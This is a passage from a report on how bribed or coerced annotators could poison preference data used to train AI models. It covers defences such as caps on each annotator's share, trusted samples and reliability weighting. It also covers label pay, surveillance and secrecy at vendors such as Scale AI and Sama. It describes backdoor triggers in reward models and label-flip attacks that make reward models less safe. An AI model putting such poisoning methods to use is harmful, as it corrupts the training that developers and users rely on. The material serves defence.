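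Collecting three votes per comparison also costs three times as much, so the same budget buys a third as many comparisons. The vendor has to choose the three annotators at random. If annotators could pick their own tasks, two bought ones could agree to take the same items and outvote the third.

### Limits on each person's share

In Anthropic's early project, fewer than 30 workers produced about 80 per cent of the main dataset, or almost 3 per cent each on average. If a developer caps each annotator at 1 per cent of the labels, it needs at least 100 annotators, and someone who wants to corrupt 5 per cent of the labels has to bribe at least five people. A cap of 0.1 per cent raises that minimum to 50. If each approach carries a 5 per cent chance of being reported, as in the earlier examples, the briber has only about an 8 per cent chance of approaching 50 people without being reported.

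The developer needs separate limits on each annotator's share of the labels for each sensitive subject and each language. A doctor who supplies 1 per cent of all the labels might still supply a third of those about a particular drug. If only four annotators speak a language, the limit for it can't be below 25 per cent, so the developer would have to hire more speakers or check more of the work itself.

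These limits have to apply to people rather than accounts, since one worker may hold several accounts. The vendor therefore has reason to check workers' identities when they sign up, so that it can tell when two accounts belong to the same person.

A strict limit also shifts work from the most experienced annotators to people who may judge less well, and it gives the vendor more people to train and more names to protect. For ordinary subjects, a limit of around 1 per cent seems a reasonable compromise, since it would have more than doubled the number of people an attacker needed in Anthropic's project without requiring thousands of annotators.

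### When most annotators are dishonest

Majority voting fails once most of the annotators are bought. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager can sometimes get good results even then. They studied people who rate the quality of items, and allowed the dishonest raters to work together and to know exactly how the honest ones behave. The manager wants to select the best items, and has to rate a few of them herself. The method has four steps:

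1. The manager assigns items to raters at random, with a limit on how many each person rates.
2. An algorithm estimates which items each rater would put at the top, including items she never saw. It has to use patterns across all the ratings, because two raters rarely judge the same item.
3. The manager rates a small random sample of items.
4. She finds the raters whose estimated choices best match her own ratings, and combines their choices to select the items.

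The manager's sample is necessary because dishonest raters can imitate honest ones. If fewer than half of the raters are honest, a dishonest group can behave just like them except that it gives high marks to different items. The ratings alone would then not show which group was honest.

The sample can be small. Suppose the manager wants to keep the best half of the items and will accept a selection whose average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.1 below the best possible. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the formula gives 200 ratings for her to make, however large the collection is.

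Each rater has far more to do. If half of the raters are honest, the corresponding formula gives 160,000 ratings per person, nearly four times the number of comparisons in Rando and Tramèr's whole dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues say this number can probably be lowered. As it stands, the result is a good argument for having a trusted sample, but not a procedure a vendor could follow.

A developer could create such a sample by choosing several hundred comparisons at random after the annotators have finished, then asking a few employees to judge them. Unlike gold questions, these comparisons don't need clear answers, and annotators can't learn to recognise them because they are chosen only after the work is done.

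The guarantee covers only average quality. If 1 per cent of the items concern a drug company, they can fill at most 2 per cent of the half the manager keeps. The method could get all of them wrong and lower the average by no more than 0.02, far less than the 0.1 she accepted. A developer worried about drug companies would need a separate trusted sample of comparisons about them.

The proof also assumes that honest raters make independent errors and roughly share the manager's ranking. The second assumption is mild for questions of quality, since someone who matches the manager's yes-or-no judgments three times in five would meet it. But on a political question, an honest annotator may rank the answers in the opposite order, and the method would then ignore her as it would a bribed colleague. The method is therefore better suited to annotators who apply the developer's standards than to annotators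 who represent the public.

The method lets each rater put only a fixed share of the items at the top, a rule that is easy to copy. Without it, a rater who gave full marks to half the items would have more influence than honest raters who gave full marks to a tenth. Anthropic's decision not to train on the strength of workers' preferences had a similar effect, because workers could not gain influence by always claiming a strong preference.

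### Finding bad labels

Bad preference labels are hard to recognise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that there is usually no true answer to compare a label with, because people may legitimately prefer different things. The finished model's performance is little help in spotting them, because it depends on all the annotators' labels together and the developer learns of it late.

Rando and Tramèr note that a developer can't find a backdoor just by searching for harmful prompts, because people write such prompts to teach models to refuse them. Searching for strange words may not work either, because all six of the other triggers Rando and Tramèr tried on the reward model worked, including a single dollar sign and a row of extra question marks.

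Duan and colleagues tested statistical detectors on the altered pictures they had used to attack image generators. Some detectors did worse than chance, and the best caught 8.6 per cent of the corrupted pairs when set to flag 5 per cent of the clean ones. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs with 200 corrupted, it would catch about 17 corrupted pairs and wrongly flag 490 clean ones.

Those pictures were designed to look good to honest annotators, who labeled them sincerely. A bribed annotator who picks an obviously bad answer should be easier to catch, because a reward model trained on other people's labels would score that answer far below the alternative. He would be harder to catch if he lied only about close comparisons, because the model would give the two answers similar scores.

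In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked inside reward models for signs of bad labels. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to find features that people could interpret. They used GPT-4o to help pick out 32 features closely related to safety. One of these responded to text that promoted harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

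They used these features to score each comparison by how much safer the chosen answer looked than the rejected one. Discarding a small number of the lowest-scoring comparisons and retraining improved the reward models' safety scores, which had been 92.3 and 94.9 out of 100. But nobody had planted false labels in the data, so the experiment didn't measure how many of a briber's labels the method would catch.

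The same scores can help an attacker. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels on a few of the highest-scoring comparisons, the reward models became much less safe, while their performance on ordinary chat hardly changed. A developer should therefore keep such scores as secret as the annotators' names.

Other methods judge the annotator instead of the label. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a test for feedback from ordinary, unvetted users. The developer shows each user answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answers. This helps catch careless clicking without needing a known answer to each question. As with gold questions, a bribed annotator could pass by lying only about the briber's subject.

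### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer can also limit the effect of doubtful labels, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) surveys several ways to do this. Some methods drop doubtful comparisons or give them less weight, some combine several reward models, and others train the model to do well even if the real data differs somewhat from the data collected.

Researchers designed most of these methods for random errors, not for false labels biased in the same direction. Duan and colleagues explain that such training may weaken the effect of corrupted comparisons, but the reward model still learns their bias, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) says that researchers have neglected deliberate attacks on datasets that are complete before training starts. It proposes versions of DPO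 meant to withstand a limited number of maliciously reversed labels.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues, in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, designed a defence for a program that asks for comparisons while it is learning. It requests many comparisons of each option and assumes that the attacker can change at most C of the m answers. If the option wins a share w of its comparisons, the defence raises that share to

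w + (1 − w) × C / (C + m)

If the attacker can change five of 20 comparisons, the program treats an option that wins 30 per cent of the time as if it had won 44 per cent. It gives the largest increases to options that did badly, in case the attacker caused their losses, so it keeps trying them for longer.

In a simulation, a program moved around an 11-by-11 grid, and the attacker wanted it to go down instead of right. With the defence, the program chose the best move 97.72 per cent of the time, the same as an undefended program that nobody attacked. But the paper's formulas and settings imply about eight trillion comparisons of each option, of which the attacker could change about five million, or fewer than one in a million. A briber who buys one of the three annotators on an item controls a third of the answers.

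The defence also requires knowing the limit C, and no algorithm can help if the attacker can change any number of answers about an item. When a developer collects only one judgment on each comparison, an attacker who has bribed the annotator controls every answer about that comparison.

None of these tests involved a bribed annotator. For now, developers have better reason to rely on separating prompt writing from ranking, limiting each person's share of the labelling and checking a trusted sample than on software meant to find or neutralise bad labels.

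### Filtering out honest minorities

The main objection to removing unusual annotators is that some of them are honest people with minority views. Suppose 10 per cent of annotators sincerely think a chatbot is too deferential to a government. If the developer drops the 10 per cent who disagree most with their colleagues on that subject, it may remove exactly these people. The model would then learn from data in which annotators falsely appear unanimous, and the developer might believe it had stopped an attack.

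Even a filter that seems neutral can shift the result. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference labels often don't reflect real preferences. It examines a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. It compares how much each person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied among random sets of prompts that person had rated. People whose ratings varied less within a theme counted as more consistent.

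Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale, so a developer that kept only them would also have made its standards stricter, perhaps unintentionally.

The figure of 18.6 per cent comes from a small number of prompts. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, and using the less consistent half reversed 11. The 17 reversals would be 18.6 per cent of about 91 prompts, and the combined 28 would be roughly 18.6 per cent of 150. Some verdicts may have changed by chance, since panels of five often disagree. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many.

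The measure is also debatable, because two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how much harm they would do, and a careful annotator who notices the difference could look inconsistent.

A filter that removes annotators who contradict themselves would keep someone who consistently holds an unpopular view. It would also keep a bribed annotator who always favours the same company, so it is a poor defence against bribery. A filter based on agreement with colleagues is more likely to catch the bribed annotator, but it also removes honest dissenters.

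Ghafouri and colleagues also found that annotators' race, sex, age, income, politics and religion explained very little of their inconsistency, so in this dataset the filter for inconsistency would probably not have removed one social group much more than another. A filter for disagreement might, because people's views often vary with their politics and religion.

A developer can also give doubtful annotators less weight instead of excluding them. Ghafouri and colleagues describe both options and acknowledge that filtering may discard valid opinions along with the noise. They recommend that someone review flagged annotators before any are excluded, but leave open whether filtering or weighting produces a better reward model.

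Comparing annotators with their own past choices would be fairer to minorities than comparing them with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They want to find people who have no real opinion, but the same repeats could show when an annotator's choices change on only one subject. An honest dissenter would mostly repeat her earlier answers, while someone who took a bribe last week might start to prefer a company she used to criticise.

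People also change their minds for honest reasons, and they are often inconsistent. On pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 17 per cent of annotators' harm ratings differed by more than 30 points. So one change is weak evidence of bribery, but a series of changes that all favour one company would justify a closer look. This check wouldn't catch an annotator bribed before the project started.

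### Tracking annotators without naming them

A developer can compare an annotator's new labels with her earlier ones only if it knows which labels are hers. If annotators are completely anonymous, the developer has to judge each label in isolation and can learn almost nothing from one that favours a drug company.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a training method that estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights each comparison accordingly. One of its datasets, MultiPref, has a code for each annotator, but another, HelpSteer2, does not, so the method uses each judgment's position in the record as a rough substitute. According to the paper, this may make the reliability estimates noisier and the method's gains less precise.

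A stable pseudonym is enough for this purpose. Suppose 40 annotators share the 42,500 comparisons, 1 per cent of the comparisons concern a certain company, and the honest choice favours it half the time. Each annotator then sees about 11 of these comparisons. An honest annotator would favour the company in all 11 only about once in 2,000 times, so a developer already worried about this company would have good reason to investigate anyone who did. But if the developer ran the same check for 1,000 companies, it would expect about 20 honest annotators to look suspicious by chance.

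Strict limits on each person's share make this kind of detection harder. If 2,000 annotators divide the same work, most never see a comparison about the company and few see more than one. Each bribe is then less valuable, but the developer can no longer recognise a bribed annotator from one project's labels and would have to track people's labels across several projects.

Tracking annotators across projects conflicts with the advice to change their codes between projects so that stolen records are harder to combine. If nobody can link the codes, an annotator who took a bribe on the last project starts the next one with a clean record. The key holder could resolve much of this conflict by keeping the links and running the checks itself. It would tell the developer which current codes look suspicious, without revealing the annotators' names or their codes on other projects. Annotators would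 then have to trust the key holder not to leak or sell the record.

A long record of which annotators are reliable would also be valuable to a briber. If training gives more weight to reliable annotators' labels, those labels are the most worth buying, and the reliability scores would show the briber whom to approach. A developer that weights labels this way should therefore limit the weight any one annotator can have, just as it limits each annotator's share of the labels.

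If a bribe comes to light only after training, the developer should delete the annotator's labels and retrain from a version of the model that had not yet learned from them. Trying to remove the effect from the finished model is less dependable. Duan and colleagues point out that this requires the developer to identify what the attacker planted and may make the model worse at other things.

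## What annotators say about pay, surveillance and secrecy

Retraining can repair a model after a bribe, but it doesn't change whatever made the annotator willing to take one. In several surveys, interviews and legal complaints from 2025 and 2026, annotators describe how much they earn, how easily they lose that income and how they feel about the companies they work for. None of the published results show whether an outsider had ever offered these workers money for particular labels, or whether they would have accepted, so any link between these accounts and bribery is an inference.

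### Pay and sudden loss of work

The most detailed figures on American workers come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that organises workers at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. They shared the survey on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbot answers, while others rated search results or wrote text.

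The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent said their employer paid for time without tasks. Someone who waits eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones averages less than $12 an hour. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance.

Work can also stop without warning. Vendors had suspended 31 per cent of respondents at some point, and 88 per cent of those went unpaid while suspended. A former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described a three-month suspension that ended only when a friendly manager stepped in. Just 14 per cent of respondents said the rules for staying in good standing were completely clear. One worker with a doctorate said people were let go at random, whether they did a good or bad job. Like Scale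 AI's mistaken bans, such experiences make the threat of dismissal a weaker deterrent to bribery.

Pay is far lower in Kenya. Grace (not her real name), the Sama worker whose biometric check-ins Arends described, earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, or about $230, after more than ten years at the company. The earlier bribe example assumed that a worker had six more months of work, faced a 5 per cent chance of detection and needed $100 to overcome reluctance. On those assumptions, the smallest acceptable bribe would be about $170 for someone on Grace's pay and about $670 for someone on the American median. Only the pay figures are real, and the $100 could be far too low for most people.

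Seventy-four per cent of the survey's respondents worried that AI would help spread disinformation, and many took pride in their work. People like this may refuse to help a stranger bias a chatbot, however badly their vendor treats them. But 55 per cent had at least one other job, so losing the annotation work would cost them only part of their income.

Vendors' income is insecure too. Silva found vendors that got between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, a year after American workers on the project won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. Workers could easily conclude that the pay rise led Google to end the contract, though the timing doesn't prove it. Appen then cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody outside the company knows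 how many contractors lost work.

Annotators have less income to lose as a project nears its end. When a large client leaves, this happens to hundreds of them at once, and many are angry.

Annotators may also struggle to find similar work. A report from the German development agency GIZ (2026) describes data work as concentrated in countries with few other jobs, high youth unemployment and weak regulation. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) draws on work with a content moderators' union, 81 questionnaires and nine months of observing workers. It found moderation work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries but only 17 major firms behind it. A worker who has fallen out with one of these firms may have no other to go to, which makes a threat to her income more frightening.

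### The complaints against Scale AI

On 27 October 2026 noyb, a European privacy group, filed five complaints about Outlier with data protection authorities, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. More than 900,000 freelancers use the platform to rate and correct AI systems' answers. In a statement quoted in AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*, noyb said that Outlier "collects huge amounts of personal data" and forces workers to undergo invasive biometric checks before they can earn money.

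According to the complaints described in Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, up to 19 trackers monitor people while they work, and the recording includes keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and a video of their face to a company called Persona, and according to the complaints, these checks recur without explanation. Four workers asked Outlier for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and none received an answer.

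Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. The company said that it tells workers about its practices and obtains their consent, and that it uses standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It said that some projects use a separate tool that records screen activity, which workers agree to and switch on themselves, and that it doesn't sell workers' personal data. Reuters doesn't report any answer from the company about the four requests.

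The complaints draw on research by DiPLab and Reversing.Works, a group that does technical analysis for trade unions. IrpiMedia's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed 35 European workers, and puts the number of tracking tools at 16. These workers earned about €1,200 a month on average, around 30 per cent less than the cost of living. Hetzscholdt's *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (2026) says the technical analysis covered the web traffic of 11 workers, but he credits the text to ChatGPT, so the number needs checking. Traffic records can show which data left a worker's browser, but Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* points out that they can't prove the recipients used it for advertising. The authorities still have to decide whether any of this was illegal.

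A replay of a work session would be more useful to a briber than a list of names, because it shows which answers the worker chose. A briber with a contact inside the vendor could check that he got the answers he paid for without asking the worker to film anything. According to noyb, trackers from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn also received workers' contact details. If so, someone could steal evidence of who works on Outlier from more companies.

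Surveillance might also catch a bribed worker. Centrum.cz reports that, under terms Outlier published in August 2026, some projects take a screenshot about once a minute, and that Outlier warns these can include private messages. The screenshots might reveal a chat with a briber, if the worker used the same computer for it, but they might equally reveal an honest worker's message to a union or a reporter.

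Outlier's bonuses give a rough idea of how much money it takes to change annotators' behaviour. Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters that, according to workers he had interviewed, the platform offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked without sleeping would have about seven minutes for each task. Outlier evidently expected the bonus to make people work very differently for a day. This doesn't show that they would lie for the same amount, especially since lying, unlike working fast, could get them dismissed.

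### Identity checks and the records they leave

Vendors have a good reason to keep checking who is doing the work. *Scams and Shadow Workers* found groups on Facebook and WhatsApp where people trade verified accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. One person passes the identity check, another does the work, often in a country where the platform pays less, and the two split the money. Some sellers are swindlers, and one took $100 from AlgorithmWatch's reporters without handing over an account. Outlier would not say directly whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. It said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts.

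Instead of bribing annotators, a briber could use this market to rent several accounts and have his own staff choose the answers. He wouldn't have to approach an annotator who might report him, and limits on each person's share of the labels would fail because his labels would be spread across accounts. A single check at sign-up can't prevent this because the account changes hands afterwards, so repeated face checks are a reasonable response.

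But every check creates a record. Outlier's privacy policy allows it to keep identity data for up to two years after someone last uses the service, or longer if the law requires, according to Centrum.cz. If people stay for a year on average, a vendor with this policy could hold files on two former workers for every current one. The files could include a passport scan and a video of the worker's face, like those hackers allegedly took from Mercor. A coercer could use them to find a worker and recognise her in the street.

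A vendor that repeats identity checks can't delete all its identity records after hiring someone, but it can keep fewer. It could compare each new video with one reference photograph and delete the video the same day. The company that holds the key to the pseudonyms could hold the photographs too. The vendor could also repeat the check only after a change, such as a new device or new bank details, and tell the worker why. Unexplained requests for a passport are dangerous because a worker who is used to them will probably also comply when an impostor sends one.

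### The search for a source at Sama

Employers, not just outsiders, can coerce annotators, because they control annotators' income. In late February 2026, two Swedish newspapers quoted unnamed Sama workers who reviewed videos from Meta's smart glasses to train its AI. The workers had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Grace told Arends that "they", presumably Sama's managers, then started looking for whoever had talked. She recalled the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". By around midnight on the day of publication, she said, Meta had emptied the workers' task queues.

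Less than two months later, Meta ended the contract. It told the BBC that it had paused the work to look into the claims, then ended it because Sama "don't meet our standards", according to MyJoyOnline's *Meta in row after workers who say they saw smart glasses users*. Sama replied that it had consistently met the standards and that nobody had told it otherwise. Sama tried to keep the work but failed, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that the 1,108 workers being laid off had six days' notice.

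Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement suggested to the BBC that Meta meant "standards of secrecy", according to LatestLY's *Meta AI Controversy*. Meta did not address the allegation that it had left because workers spoke out. Neither Meta nor Sama responded to Arends before she published Grace's account.

One worker gave the account of the search under a false name, and nobody has confirmed it independently. It is consistent with what another employee had already told the Swedish newspapers about watching the videos: "If you start asking questions, you are gone" (reprinted in NDTV's *Meta Fires Kenyan Company Whose Workers Revealed Ray-Ban AI Glasses Recorded Users*).

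The threat in this account was meant to keep people quiet, and nobody demanded a false label. But people who are afraid to talk about disturbing videos may also be afraid to report that a stranger has offered them money. A manager who can make staff keep quiet can probably also make them favour certain answers. Coercion here means using a threat to get a judgment that the instructions don't call for, or to stop an annotator from reporting pressure. Ordinary instructions are not coercion, since a developer is entitled to tell annotators how to judge.

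American workers describe less dramatic pressure. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they refused to sign a consent form for disturbing material. A worker on Google projects said the man in charge told her team to get their times down or lose their jobs. Under such pressure, annotators learn to put their manager's wishes ahead of their own judgment, even though the pressure doesn't favour any particular company or politician.

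*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama was liquidating its assets in November 2026 and blamed lawsuits. A vendor that closes may leave behind biometric records and lists of who worked on what. Developers could use their contracts to require that these files be deleted, and then check that they were.

### The dispute over non-disclosure

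Vendors have good reasons to keep some things secret. In 2023 Scale AI said it had set up Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, separately "to protect customer confidentiality", according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary*. When Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to stop Meta from learning Google's plans. Annotators also see users' private material, including videos, and a rule against copying it protects the people shown. Hiding the client's name makes it harder to find the annotators who work for a particular developer.

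Vendors also keep quiet about how they catch cheats, and for the same reason some don't tell suspended workers what they did wrong. A Mechanical Turk worker objected that this punishes honest people along with the dishonest. A vendor could tell workers which tasks raised suspicion and let them appeal to a person, without revealing how it flagged those tasks.

Critics reply that companies use confidentiality to hide how they treat workers. Dias quotes Appen's terms, which tell workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups or chats. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told her that all workers should know who they work for and how much profit their work generates. Some workers want to know for reasons of conscience. Dias cites an investigation that found African gig workers had unknowingly done tasks for a secret American military unit.

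The Sama case supports arguments both for and against secrecy. A strict duty of silence would have protected the glasses' owners by stopping workers from describing what they had seen, but it would also have kept the owners from learning that strangers were watching. After the newspapers published their reports, Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta, and Kenya's opened an investigation.

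Non-disclosure agreements can also make workers more dependent on a vendor. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the agreements prevented her from giving details of her work on her résumé. If she can't describe her experience to other employers, she has more to fear from losing her current job.

Confidentiality agreements could help a briber. An annotator who receives a strange offer may want to ask a colleague, a union or a lawyer about it before going to the vendor, but she can't explain it properly without saying what she works on. Unless the agreement makes an exception, asking for advice breaches it. If she has told the briber which project she is on, he can also threaten to report her for that and demand the labels without paying. No such case is publicly known.

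### Private names and public conditions

A developer can publish a lot about annotators' jobs without saying who they are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* names 28 vendors and gives median pay for employees and contractors, while keeping most of the workers anonymous. Pay rates, notice periods, suspension rules and the number of complaints would be of little use to a briber, but they would let workers compare vendors and let outsiders check a developer's promises about its suppliers.

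Publishing vendors' names carries more risk, because it tells an attacker which company to hack or whose staff to approach. The risk is small for a platform with 900,000 workers, and Silva found 30 vendors through public sources anyway. But if a small firm supplies a developer's only six Amharic-speaking annotators, naming it would narrow the search to a few people. The developer could name that firm after the project ends, or list all its vendors together without saying which languages or subjects each one covers.

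Workers' stories need the same care. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the job title, vendor and state of some anonymous workers, along with a few details of their family life or health. A colleague or manager could probably recognise some of them. Giving only the vendor, or only the state, would make them harder to identify and take little away from what they say about their pay.

### Protections for annotators who come forward

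Silva calls for clear and accessible ways for workers to report abuses and seek remedies. Someone outside the vendor should run the channel for reporting bribes and threats, because the person applying the pressure may be a team leader. Sama offered its dismissed workers counselling, but Grace said the counsellors spent lunchtimes with top management. The suspended Outlier worker emailed support and got a reply that seemed automated. A channel run by the vendor also disappears if the vendor closes, so the developer should pay for it and keep it open after the contract ends.

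An annotator could contact an independent lawyer through this channel under her pseudonym. Her non-disclosure agreement would have to state that she may do so, and that she may talk to the police and a union. Legal help matters particularly for independent contractors, about a fifth of those surveyed in America, because they lack many of the rights of employees. They may have no protection from retaliation unless their contract includes it.

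Protecting the income of an annotator who reports a threat would be cheap. Six months' pay would be about $1,400 for someone on Grace's wage and about $11,300 for the median American in the survey. The larger sum is about 2 per cent of the $500,000 contract Lambert described.

Workers have occasionally won some of these protections. In 2024, contractors who worked on Google Help for the vendor Accenture negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks' severance pay and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Their contract shows that a vendor can operate on such terms, but not whether the terms make anyone harder to bribe. Appen's loss of the Google contract a year after the pay rise suggests that gains at one vendor may not last. A developer could protect them by requiring the same notice and minimum pay from every vendor it uses. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that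 no major technology company has adopted the standards that they and other groups recommend.

No published study seems to have measured whether a reporting channel, legal support or steadier pay reduces bribery. A vendor could partly test a reporting channel by sending its annotators fake bribe offers, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails, and comparing how many annotators report them before and after the channel opens. The vendor would have to tell annotators beforehand that this might happen and promise not to punish anyone who accepts an offer. Otherwise annotators might see the tests as a trap and trust the vendor even less when a real briber contacts them.
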